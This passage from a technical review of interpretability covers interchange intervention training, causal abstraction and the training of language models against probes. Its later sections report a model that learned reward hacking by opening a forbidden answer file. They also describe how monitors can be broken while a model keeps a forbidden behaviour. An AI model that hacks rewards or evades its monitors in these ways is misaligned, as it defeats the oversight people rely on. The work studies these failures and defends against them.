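| Read each bit separately and predict whether both are 1 | 1 |

Training the network to reconstruct the input from the concepts is one way to make it read different pairs differently. If it also reads each bit separately, the only readings left are the correct one and the one that flips both bits. The second task then rules out the flipped reading, because it would turn (0, 0) into (1, 1).

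The count assumes that the input reveals the true concepts unambiguously and that the concepts determine the label. Marconato and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, every best-fitting solution for methods based on probabilistic logic is a mixture of the readings counted here. So if only the correct reading fits, a network that reaches the best possible fit cannot be using a shortcut, but if two readings fit, there are infinitely many mixtures of them. In experiments on four datasets, shortcuts appeared even when the data was plentiful and unbiased, and no remedy worked everywhere without concept labels.

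An ordinary concept bottleneck also has to learn the rule, which leaves more room for error. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies this case without concept labels. People then name the concepts only after training, so reordering the concepts or consistently renaming their values does no harm if the learned rule compensates. Flipping both bits is therefore harmless here, although it is a shortcut when the names are fixed in advance. For exclusive-or, 168 combinations of a reading and a rule fit all the labels. Of these, 8 are harmless renamings of the correct solution and 160 are shortcuts.

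Another of their examples shows how such a shortcut fails on new inputs. The network sees two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. It trains on even–even, odd–odd and odd–even pairs, but never even–odd. A network can reduce each digit to 0 for even or 1 for odd and subtract the second from the first, which gives the correct answers 0, 0 and 1. But an even digit followed by an odd one gives −1, which is wrong. This solution is much simpler than recognising each of the ten digits and adding the pair, and in their experiments networks often learned rules that were too simple.

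Bortolotti and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, only the shortcuts that assign each combination a definite reading and each reading a definite label need to be ruled out. If none of these shortcuts fits the training data, any model that fits the data perfectly has the intended concepts and rule, up to harmless renaming. In practice, existing models often failed to meet this condition, even with several remedies combined. Remedies that help when the rule is given did not carry over to models that had to learn it.

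## Training on cause and effect: interchange intervention training

A concept label specifies only the value a unit should have on one input. Interchange intervention training also specifies, through the loss, how the output should change if someone replaces that value. Geiger and colleagues introduced the method and tested it on images, navigation commands and pairs of sentences.

### Causal abstraction

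The method treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. An algorithm's variables might be the digits it has recognised, while a network's variables are its individual units. To intervene on a variable, an experimenter sets its value directly instead of using its rule, then computes everything that depends on it as usual.

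An algorithm has far fewer variables than a network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) compares this to the study of weather or an economy, where researchers group huge numbers of small quantities into a few larger ones. The grouping is a causal abstraction if interventions on the larger quantities have the same effects as the matching interventions on the small ones.

For a neural network, the designer first chooses an alignment, which assigns a group of units to each variable V of the algorithm. The test is then an interchange intervention on both models, with base input b and source input s. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network with respect to V if

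network(b, s, units for V) = algorithm(b, s, V) for every b and s

where each side is the output after the swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs (b, s) that satisfy this equation. With many possible inputs, researchers estimate it from a random sample.

The training loss measures how far the two sides differ:

interchange loss = Σ loss(algorithm(b, s, V), network(b, s, units for V))

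where the sum runs over pairs of inputs. Because the same network computes the swapped-in value from the source, the error flows back through both runs, and the weights below the swap receive a correction from each. The proof that zero loss guarantees a causal abstraction is short. No term of the sum can be negative, so if the total is zero, every term is zero and every swap gives the right output.

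If the algorithm has several variables, Geiger and colleagues add one such loss for each and swap one variable at a time. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover swapping two variables at once.

### One update to a small network

The small network that checks whether both its inputs are true illustrates how training works. Its swap accuracy is 81.25%. It computes A = 0.45 × first input + 0.05 × second input and B = 0.05 × first input + 0.5 × second input, and outputs true when A + B is more than 1.

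One of its six failures occurs when the value of A from source (true, false) is swapped into base (true, true). A is 0.45 on the source, and B is 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 on the base. The network outputs false because their sum is exactly 1, not more than 1. The algorithm takes "true" for the first input from the source and "true" for the second from the base, so it outputs true. The swap changed the network's answer even though A's original value on the base, 0.5, also meant "the first input is true".

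Four of the six failures fall exactly on the threshold, like this one, and the other two reach only 0.95. A single training update fixes all six. The published weights match an update on the swap of A with base (false, true) and source (true, false). In that swap, A is 0.45 and B is 0.5, so the network's score is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05. A logistic function converts that score to a probability of 0.4875 for "true", which is 0.5125 below the target of 1. With a step size of 0.1, each weight rises by 0.05125 times the value it multiplies.

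The first weight of A rises from 0.45 to 0.5012 and the second weight of B from 0.5 to 0.5512. The two weights of 0.05 don't change, because they multiply inputs that are 0 in this swap. The threshold falls from 1 to 0.9488, and the output now multiplies A by 1.0231 and B by 1.0256. Repeating the swap above gives 1.0231 × 0.5012 + 1.0256 × 0.6012 = 1.13, which is well over the threshold. All 32 swaps now give the right answer.

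The loss is still above zero, and A still depends slightly on the second input. Interchange intervention accuracy measures only whether the final output is right, so it can be perfect despite some leakage between the hidden values, as long as the leakage is too weak to change an answer.

### Digits that point to other digits

In the first of the three larger experiments, each input is a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit is a pointer. The answer is the top-right digit if the pointer is 0 to 3, the bottom-left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right digit if it is 7 to 9. The training images never show a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, a 4, 5 or 6 at the bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 at the bottom right. In the test images, the pointer selects digits in positions where they never appeared during training.

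The reference algorithm recognises the four digits and then looks up the one that the pointer selects. Geiger and colleagues used a standard image network and divided one of its early layers into quadrants, each aligned with the digit in the same quadrant of the image. Suppose the base image's pointer is a 2, which selects the top-right digit, and that digit is a 5 in the base image and a 9 in the source. If the layer's top-right quadrant is replaced with the one from the source, the network should output 9.

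Training also included typed swaps, which move a value between variables of the same type. For example, a 3 may appear at the bottom left in training. A typed swap can copy its representation into the top-right quadrant, and the network should then treat the 3 as the top-right digit.

The comparison included a network trained so that the four digits could be decoded from their quadrants, much as with hint losses. It also included a network trained with data augmentation, which copied quadrants between the images themselves. The table gives percentages.

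| Training | Correct answers, training data | Correct answers, test | Swap accuracy, training data | Swap accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.10 | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Decodable digits | 99.64 | 0.00 | 89.35 | 20.50 |
| Interchange | 99.60 | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |
| Interchange and decodable digits | 99.60 | 96.01 | 99.10 | 96.64 |
| Data augmentation | 99.40 | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |
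| Interchange without typed swaps | 99.41 | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |

Making the digits decodable didn't help by itself, but it added two points when the network also trained on swaps. Interchange training failed almost completely without typed swaps. Ordinary swaps move a top-right digit only to the top right of another image, so they never put a 3 there. Typed swaps do, so the network trains on the missing combinations in its hidden layers.

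Data augmentation, which gives the network the same training through its input pixels, reached 90.90%. Most of the improvement over standard training therefore seems to come from learning that digits mean the same thing in every position. Teaching this through hidden representations instead adds only 3 to 5 percentage points.

The network trained without typed swaps also had the highest swap accuracy on the training data, 99.47%, but only 16.88% on the test data. High interchange intervention accuracy, like high accuracy on ordinary answers, can fail to generalize beyond the training data, so it needs its own out-of-distribution test.

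### Commands and sentences

In the ReaSCAN navigation task, a network receives a command such as "walk to the small red circle" and a grid of objects, and outputs the actions that take an agent to the target. The reference algorithm extracts the size, colour and shape from the command, finds the matching object, computes its horizontal and vertical distance from the agent, and outputs the actions. Geiger and colleagues assigned size, colour and shape to three equal parts of the network's representation of the command's noun, and the two distances to the two halves of the state from which the network starts generating the actions.

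The table covers four kinds of input that were absent from training. It gives the percentage of action sequences that were correct at every step, averaged over three runs.

| Test | Standard | Decodable variables | Interchange | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow squares | 56.0 | 76.9 | 74.1 | 80.4 |
| Small cylinders | 41.7 | 39.5 | 65.7 | 74.8 |
| Targets south-west of the agent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 14.7 |
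| Sequences of 11 to 13 actions | 5.7 | 9.1 | 10.2 | 25.8 |

Interchange training helped most with new combinations of familiar properties, but the last two tests stayed hard. The longest test sequences had only three more actions than the training maximum of 10, and a network that computed the two distances and then walked them would have succeeded. Swap accuracy on these two tests was also low, at 11.8% and 8.5% even for the combined method, so the networks had learned parts of the algorithm but not how to run it in general.

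The third task more clearly distinguishes getting the right answer from performing the intended computation. The network reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. A useful intermediate step is to compare their verb phrases. For example, "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eats some bread". Earlier work found that BERT, a pretrained language model, reached about 90% on this task and partly represented such relations. Geiger and colleagues trained it to represent the relation between the verb phrases at the position of the first sentence's verb.

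Many swaps in this task leave the correct output unchanged, and the network learns little from them. So for each base example, Geiger and colleagues sampled 20 sources and tried to include ten that would change the correct output. When the variable was aligned to layer 6 or later, ordinary accuracy and swap accuracy both came close to 100%. Results were worse at earlier layers, perhaps because the network needs several layers to combine the words before it can compare the phrases.

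Networks trained with data augmentation, which replaced whole verb phrases in the input, also gave perfect answers. But their swap accuracy was very low, so they did not keep the relation where the designers looked for it. They may still have followed the algorithm and computed the relation somewhere else, since a low score is evidence only against the alignment tested. Only interchange training produced networks in which a person could read the relation at a known place.

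### Work done outside the intended parts

A network can pass every swap it trains on while other parts of it also influence the answer. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, illustrate the problem with a network that should compute 3x + 2. Suppose its output is the sum of three parts, and only the first is aligned with the algorithm:

first part = 3x + 2, second part = x, third part = −x

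The second and third parts cancel, so the output is always right. Swapping the first part also gives the right output. With base 4 and source 1, the sum is 5 + 4 − 4 = 5, which is 3 × 1 + 2. But if an experimenter swaps the second part instead, the sum is 14 + 1 − 4 = 11. It should stay at 14, because the second part is outside the algorithm. Ordinary interchange training never makes this swap, so it doesn't discourage the network from using such parts.

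Gupta and colleagues add it in a variant called strict interchange intervention training. The extra loss is

strictness loss = Σ loss(correct output for b, network(b, s, unaligned part))

which penalises the network whenever a swap outside the intended circuit changes the answer. They compared the two methods on 16 small transformers that learned programs compiled by Tracr. Under both methods, swaps of the aligned parts gave the right output every time on validation data. Yet after ordinary interchange training, swaps of parts outside the circuit often changed the output, and after strict training they rarely did.

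Strict training still allows an unaligned part to contribute a constant, because a swap doesn't alter it. To look for such contributions, Gupta and colleagues replaced a part's values with their average and found that only parts inside the circuit mattered. When they replaced the values with zero instead, some outside parts mattered too. The intended circuits may therefore not be quite the true ones, although many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it puts a network in a state far from any it normally reaches.

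Gupta and colleagues used strict training to build a collection of 86 transformers for testing interpretability tools. Compiled networks have known circuits, but their weights are mostly zeros. The weights of these trained networks are more like those of ordinary ones. In tests on the collection, a tool that searches for circuits through interventions clearly beat one that learns which parts to mask, although earlier comparisons had rated the two about equal. Each network is very small and performs only one task, so it is unclear how well the results apply to large language models.

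Another difficulty is that swaps can combine hidden values that no real input produces together, as they do in the two-input network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that such unnatural states are common. In a language model, an additional loss brought them closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. But a swap could still work through a pathway the network never uses on real inputs. Training with swaps raises the same concern, because a network could learn correct responses to unnatural states separately from its responses to real ones. Testing on unfamiliar real inputs, such as the missing digit combinations, partly guards against this.

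### Predicting blood glucose

The designer must supply the algorithm, and outside artificial tasks the available one may be imperfect. Esponera and Cinà (2025), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for preclinical trials. The simulator uses 13 variables, such as the glucose in the stomach and the insulin in the liver, to describe how glucose and insulin move through the body. Their network has a small module for each variable, connected as in the simulator. It predicts a patient's blood glucose 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes after breakfast.

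The simulator works in small time steps and contains feedback loops, whereas the network computes the final value directly. Esponera and Cinà therefore collapsed the steps into one and removed the terms that created the loops. With this simplified simulator as the reference, interchange training lowered the average error at all four times, and results varied less between runs. The mean squared error fell by about 96 (mg/dL)² at 60 minutes and 128 (mg/dL)² at 120 minutes.

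This is encouraging but weak evidence. Esponera and Cinà tested the networks on 30 simulated patients, the ranges of results with and without interchange training overlapped, and they did not test the differences for statistical significance. The simplification also changed the glucose values the network had to predict. When they returned to the unaltered simulator, none of four network designs improved on every measure at every time. The best of these models had a mean squared error of 1,521 at 120 minutes, compared with 1,207 for an earlier model that also used expert knowledge, though the two studies tested different patients.

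The interchange loss was useful as a diagnostic because it can be broken down by module, so a designer can see which parts of the simulator the network reproduces poorly. The modules for glucose in the blood plasma, in the tissues and under the skin had the largest shares of the loss. A designer can't tell from the breakdown whether the simulator itself is right. As Esponera and Cinà point out, if the reference model contains a mistake, interchange training aligns the network with the mistake.

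Researchers have also applied interchange intervention training to language models. One study used swaps while compressing BERT into a smaller model, which improved the smaller model's results on several benchmarks. Another taught models about the individual characters inside the word pieces they read. The *pyvene* software (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) can run interchange training on any layer of a model such as GPT-2, which removes much of the engineering work. Choosing a good alignment still takes trial and error. Geiger and colleagues found that the choice substantially affected how well the network generalised in the navigation task, and that layers closer to the output did not work in the digit task.

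### Learning the mapping instead of the network

In much of the work on large language models, researchers keep the network fixed and instead train a mapping that locates the algorithm's variables in it. They need a mapping because networks usually spread a variable over many units. The mapping φ is a reversible function that rewrites a hidden representation h in new coordinates. An experimenter computes φ(h) for the base and the source, copies some coordinates from the source to the base, applies φ in reverse, and runs the rest of the network on the result. Training adjusts φ until the network's outputs after these swaps match the algorithm's.

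An interchange intervention with a simple mapping can be more informative than a probe. Wu and colleagues studied how the language model Pythia-6.9B chooses "he" or "she" after a name. A linear probe could read the gender with 100% accuracy from almost every layer and position. Swapping activations along a single learned direction changed the pronoun at far fewer places, so most of the places where the probe succeeded did not control the answer in this way.

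A flexible mapping is another matter. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ may be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, under four further conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
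- Every output is reachable from some state of each layer.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in their proper order.

A swap can succeed even if the network never computed the swapped variable. Each layer's hidden state still identifies the input, so the mapping can compute any variable the algorithm needs from that state. After the swap, the mapping can produce a hidden state that makes the remaining layers give the required output.

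Sutter and colleagues found that such mappings are often learnable too. One task used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The reference algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a mapping built from an eight-layer reversible network, swap accuracy was close to 100% at every stage of a Pythia model's training, including before training, when its weights were random. The flexible mappings also succeeded on two smaller models that never learned the task.

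The experiments did not always match the theorem. In a task about whether two pairs of objects match, the flexible mapping reached only about 50% for an algorithm that stores a copy of the first object. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the mapping still being too small. On the name task, the mappings also failed on test sentences with names that were not in the mappings' training data. A mapping that had found the network's own variable for word order should have worked with new names.

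Interchange training is less exposed to this objection because the designer fixes the mapping in advance. If the mapping only picks out a set of units, a network with random weights can't score well. But training adjusts the network's weights to pass the swaps, and those weights are flexible too. The digit network without typed swaps fitted its training swaps almost perfectly but failed on new ones, much like the mappings that failed on new names.

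### How to tell a good mapping from an empty one

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply by accepting the theorem. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some mapping makes the swaps work, because the mapping lets a person control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on untried inputs or after further training.

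Their example is a child who sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether both pairs match or both differ. If the child compares each pair and then compares the two results, the same procedure should work when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails with arrows, the explanation was too general. In a network, the mapping must also send new inputs to the right values. A mapping that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to do this.

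This answer is convincing as a definition of what people want from an explanation, but it makes the question empirical, and a single swap score isn't enough to settle it. Sutter and colleagues also consider generalisation crucial, though they note that their flexible mappings did generalise to ordinary held-out data. The new inputs therefore have to differ from the old ones in a way that matters, as the new names did.

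Another response is to allow only linear mappings. In the Pythia experiment, a linear mapping's score rose roughly in step with the model's performance, which suggests that the score depended on something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but could not justify it formally, and the linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model. Linear mappings can also miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) therefore trains non-linear mappings through swaps, which again makes it unclear how much the mapping contributes to the result.

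Linearity isn't a sufficient safeguard either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear mappings connect causally unrelated features so that they jointly imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, a mapping made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Simple rotations were too limited to find meaningful representations on the harder tasks, while more flexible linear mappings made such false pathways more likely. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network each variable is represented. Establishing this requires a separate correspondence between particular parts of the network and particular variables, which the designer chooses at the start of interchange training.

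## What monitors can still read after training on them

Interchange training can produce a network that passes the swaps it was trained on but fails others. Training on a probe raises a similar problem. A probe fitted to an ordinary network gives evidence about what that network represents, but if the network is then trained to lower the probe's score, a low score may show only that the training lowered it, not that the network stopped representing what the probe detected.

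In November 2026, Fel and colleagues tested what probes can still read after this kind of training, using image classifiers and language models with up to 32 billion parameters. They work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in such training. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises Silico, a platform for understanding and debugging models, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* puts its price at $1,000 per month per enterprise user. However, the experiments include several cases in which the company's own probes stopped working.

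### Expression and reliance

A model expresses a concept if the concept is present in its output or its hidden representations. It relies on the concept if changing the concept would change its output. For example, a language model has to rely on recognising harm to refuse a harmful request, but its answer should not express anything harmful. Readers can usually judge what an answer expresses, but they need access to the model's computation to judge what it relies on, because reliance depends on what the model would have done if the concept had been different.

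To reduce reliance, Fel and colleagues first find a direction v in the hidden representation that corresponds to the concept. They then add a loss:

reliance loss = average of (effect of the concept on the model's score)²

They compare several measures of this effect. The gradient measure is the rate at which the score changes as the representation moves along v. Gradient × input multiplies that rate by the representation's current position along v. The shuffle measure replaces that position with another example's and records how much the score changes. It is an interchange intervention in which the score should not change.

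Suppose a bird classifier computes its score as 3 × bird + 2 × background, and the background value for one photograph is 2. The gradient measure is 2, which gives a penalty of 4. Gradient × input is 2 × 2 = 4, which gives a penalty of 16. Both penalties disappear if training lowers the background weight to 0. But training can also eliminate the second penalty by making the earlier layers set the background value to 0, which removes the background from the representation.

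### Five levels of monitoring

Whether a concept is still readable depends on the monitor. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels, each allowing more of the original monitor to change.

| Level | Monitor | What a successful reading shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe, unchanged | The old monitor still works |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The concept is readable there along some direction |
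| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | The information is still there in some form |
| 4 | A new probe at another layer | The information is somewhere in the model |
| 5 | A different model that reads the input or output | The concept is recognisable from outside |

Success at level 5 is no evidence about the trained model's own representations. The difference between levels 1 and 2 matters most in practice, because fitting a new probe requires labelled examples of the concept, and someone has to notice that the old probe needs replacing.

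Most results below use AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random example with the concept than to a random example without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Birds on land and water

The clearest experiment uses photographs of land birds and water birds. Koh and colleagues had also changed backgrounds to test their concept bottlenecks, but this experiment has only two classes. All 2,066 training images show land birds on land and water birds on water, so a network can learn to predict the labels from either the bird or the background. The test images show both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. Fel and colleagues report the worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

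To find the background direction, the researchers showed another 64 birds on both backgrounds and subtracted the average representation of the land images from that of the water images. This required no labels for the birds. They then trained all the layers of DINOv2, a pretrained image model, with a penalty on its final representation. Worst-group accuracy was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with the penalty, depending on which version they used.

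The penalties differed much more in their effect on the monitor. The original probe stayed nearly perfect under the gradient measure and two measures based on random noise, but the most accurate penalties reduced it to about chance. When Fel and colleagues froze DINOv2 and trained only the part that computes the answer, every penalty reached at least 94% and preserved the original probe. A network can therefore stop relying on the background while still representing it. But if training can also change the representation, good behaviour doesn't guarantee that the monitor still works.

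### What happened to the background concept

Three changes can make the original probe fail. One is that the network starts to represent the background along new directions. This happened when the penalty was fixed on the original direction. The penalty didn't cover the new directions, and the task loss continued to reward any use of the background because it still predicted every training label. A new linear probe can still detect the background after this kind of change.

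Fel and colleagues therefore recomputed the direction during training, usually every 100 steps. When they compared intervals, recomputing it every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to about 95% after the first update, and accuracy stayed there. With an interval of 5,000 steps, the network started relying on the background again between updates.

The background can also disappear from the representation. With gradient × input, the average representations of land and water images merged within each class of bird, and a new nonlinear probe couldn't read the background either. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is gone, but this one was more flexible than the part of the network that computed the answer, so that part probably couldn't read the background. Fel and colleagues could keep the background in the representation by blocking the part of the training signal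 that shrinks the background value. The network then had to reduce its reliance on the background by changing how it used that value.

Finally, the background can remain in a form that only a nonlinear probe can read. Suppose a layer has two values that are both 1 or both −1 for land, while for water one is 1 and the other is −1. Each value averages 0 on both backgrounds, and no weighted sum of the two separates land from water. Their product is 1 for land and −1 for water, so a probe that can compute it can separate them.

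Fel and colleagues got a similar result when they applied LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, at layer 9 of DINOv2. LEACE makes the average representation the same for both backgrounds. The original probe fell to 0.44 and a new linear probe reached only 0.59, but nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could read the background again. As with leakage in a concept bottleneck, the information survived in a form that the obvious check, a linear probe at the same layer, missed. The reliance penalties did better at this layer, with worst-group accuracy between 85.9% and 93.8% and the original probe at 0.98 or higher.

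How often the direction is recomputed can affect which monitor is needed. In a small artificial network, Fel and colleagues removed a concept's direction completely and recomputed it at different intervals. With at least 20 steps between updates, a linear probe explained 90% to 93% of the concept's variation. With 10 steps or fewer, it explained at most 1.4%, but a nonlinear probe explained 99%. The network's accuracy stayed close to the best possible with the concept, so the network was still using the concept. This was a single run of a very small network, and full removal is harsher than a penalty, but the result suggests that linear probes alone may not be enough when the direction is recomputed often.

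### The best detector is not the best target

A probe's direction can work well for reading a concept but poorly for training against it. Suppose one value in the network is the sum of background and lighting, and another is lighting alone. The best probe for background subtracts the second value from the first to cancel the lighting. The probe's direction therefore involves both values, even though a change in the background changes only the first.

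If the model's score is the sum of the two values, it depends on the background. But moving along the probe's direction raises the first value and lowers the second by the same amount, so the score doesn't change and a penalty on that direction is zero. A penalty along the direction in which the background changes the representation would detect the dependence. The difference between the two averages estimates that direction. In one comparison with DINOv2 frozen, penalising this estimated direction gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, compared with about 80% when penalising an ordinary probe's direction.

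### Using a probe's score as a loss or as a reward

Because language models produce text that a probe can score, designers can also choose whether to use the score only as a reward or let the gradient flow through the probe as well. Suppose a harmfulness probe scores two possible answers at 0.9 and 0.2. If the score is only a reward, training makes the second answer more likely. If the gradient also flows through the probe, training adjusts the weights so that the first answer gets a lower score too, even though its words stay the same.

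When the probe's score is used as a reward, training doesn't directly push the scored representation towards a lower score. The representation can still change as the model trains, so the score may drift. To prevent this, a frozen copy of the starting model can process the text and supply the representations for the probe. The copy's weights never change, so the same text always receives the same score.

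Researchers have shown that language models can keep a forbidden behaviour while a monitor's score falls. Behaviour therefore needs a test separate from the probe that supplied the training signal.

### Sycophancy

Fel and colleagues tested a reliance penalty on sycophancy, the tendency to give in to the user. They asked OLMo 3, an open language model, multiple-choice questions, told it that its answers were wrong, and measured sycophancy as the share of answers it changed. This share rises when OLMo trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, although a language model classified fewer than 1% of these training answers as sycophantic. Most preferred answers come from a model that is over ten times as sycophantic as the model that wrote the rejected ones, so OLMo may be learning a general difference between the two models.

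Removing 30,000 of the pairs that most strongly activated a sycophancy probe helped only slightly. A gradient × input penalty on the difference between the scores of preferred and rejected answers kept sycophancy near its earlier level and preserved the benefits of the training. It also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. The shuffle and noise penalties, which had worked in the bird experiments, did not help.

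In the 7-billion-parameter model, the original sycophancy direction's detection score fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a new linear probe scored perfectly throughout training. However, the probe test was easy because it used replies built from five pairs of templates, such as "Sorry, my previous answer was incorrect" and "I stand by my answer". A new probe could succeed by recognising an apology, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it would detect subtler sycophancy.

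### Reading a forbidden file

To study reward hacking (getting a reward in a way the designer did not intend), Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to combine given numbers into a target number. The prompt states a range that contains the target. The exact target is in a file that the prompt forbids the model to open. The model gets the most reward for a correct first attempt, which favours opening the file.

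With ordinary training, the model opened the file in about 15% of attempts at first and in 100% within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. Dropping the attempts in which it opened the file from the training data prevented this in only one of three runs. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward almost eliminated the behaviour and raised honest solving to between 96% and 98%. This worked whether the gradient flowed through the probe, the score was used only as a reward, or a separate frozen model supplied the score.

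The choice of method made a large difference to the original probe. Its accuracy fell from 98% before training to 57% after 150 updates with gradients through the probe, where guessing would give 50%. With the other methods, it stayed between 87% and 90%. A new linear probe reached 97% or 98% in every case. For these tests, Fel and colleagues passed text written by the model before training through the trained model, so the results show that the trained model still represents the old kind of cheating distinctly, but not that a probe would recognise a new kind.

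The improvement carried over to chess puzzles, where another forbidden file contained the best move. The untrained model opened the file in 30% of puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary training on the number task, it opened the file in 99% of puzzles. The models trained with a probe opened it in at most 0.4% and solved 48% to 71% honestly. Honesty was unusually easy in the number task because the target was always the lowest number in the stated range, so a model that noticed this could get the full reward without the file. The chess results are better evidence that the penalty is useful when there is no such regularity to learn.

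### Harmful answers

The harmfulness experiments build on work by Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. They started from Mistral 7B, which had no training to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusal behaviour someone had removed. Probe scores were the only signal for making the answers safer. For a token with probe score z, where a positive score means harmful, the loss is

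probe loss = max(0, 1 + z)

A score of 2 gives a loss of 3, and any score of −1 or lower gives no loss. A second term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless requests.

When Libon and colleagues kept the probe fixed, its loss fell to zero, but the harmfulness of the answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they updated the probe after each change to the model, harmfulness fell substantially. New linear probes then detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, similar to the 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. They also trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty. Its honesty score under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, and new probes still detected dishonesty almost perfectly.

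The probe loss specifies only what an answer should avoid. The safer models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. One model answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and others often produced broken text. With the dishonesty training, however, answers stayed coherent.

Fel and colleagues compared this method with a reward based on the difference between the average representations of harmful and safe answers. The representations came from a frozen copy of the starting model. The table shows results on requests they did not use to select the models.

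| Model | Training | Harmfulness | Safe requests answered | Original probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 0.73 | 91% | 0.87 |
| Mistral | Updated probe, with gradients | 0.21 | 91% | 0.64 |
| Mistral | Frozen copy, reward only | 0.01 | 67% | 0.84 |
| Llama | None | 0.72 | 89% | 0.87 |
| Llama | Updated probe, with gradients | 0.30 | 86% | 0.52 |
| Llama | Frozen copy, reward only | 0.03 | 81% | 0.85 |

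The reward made the answers much less harmful and kept the original probe working, but it also made the models refuse more safe requests. Fel and colleagues describe the increase as "a few more refusals", which understates the Mistral result. Each setting had only one training run.

Training can preserve information in a network and still break the monitor that someone was using to read it, so the two studies' results on monitoring are compatible. Libon and colleagues fitted new probes after training and found that these worked. Fel and colleagues also found that new linear probes worked, reaching 0.84 to 0.86 after 50 updates with gradients through the probe, but the original probe had fallen to between 0.58 and 0.64, whether or not the training probe received updates.

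Two controls suggest that gradients through the probe cause most of the damage. Using the same probe only as a reward left the original monitor's score at 0.84 to 0.86. When Fel and colleagues added a gradient through the original probe to another training method, that probe's score dropped by 0.15 on Mistral (to 0.67) and by 0.10 on Llama (to 0.74).

A probe can still separate harmful from safe answers after the direction along which they differ has changed a lot. On Mistral, the difference between the harmful and safe averages rotated by about 50 degrees under the frozen-copy reward, yet the original probe still scored 0.84.

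Longer training sharpened the contrast. After 400 updates on Mistral with gradients through the probe, the original probe scored 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than safe ones. New linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87, and nonlinear probes scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher. Under the frozen-copy reward, the original probe still scored 0.85 after the same number of updates, but the answers to harmful requests had become long moralising passages, and the model answered only 40% of safe requests.

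### An earlier test on toxicity

A smaller study had already found a difference between the two uses of a probe. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained Gemma-3-1B to respond to toxic comments without being toxic. In one method, the model wrote five responses to each comment, and the ones a probe scored least and most toxic became the preferred and rejected answers. The gradient did not pass through the probe. In the other method, the model learned to predict toxic comments, and the probe's score was added to the loss, with gradients passing through the probe.

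The table compares each method with a version that didn't use probes. For the preference method, that version used a text classifier to pick the answers. "Held-out" probes existed before training but weren't used in it.

| Method | Toxic responses | Training probe (AUROC) | Held-out probes (AUROC) | New probes (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
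| Preferences, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Comments, one probe as a loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Comments, ten probes as a loss | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before this training, 22% or 23% of the model's responses were toxic. Using probes to choose the preferred answers reduced toxicity, and the probes used in training still worked almost as well. Using a probe as a loss slightly lowered that probe's AUROC and barely reduced toxicity. Training on the text classifier's choices damaged the probes most, even though it used no probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing answers by probe score encourages the model to keep the features the probe uses.

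This agrees with Goodfire's results in direction, but it is weak evidence. Each method was run only once, and the toxicity rates come from 100 comments, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three responses. The two methods also used different kinds of training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of gradients as well as the harmfulness controls do.

### Rewarding a behaviour the designer wants

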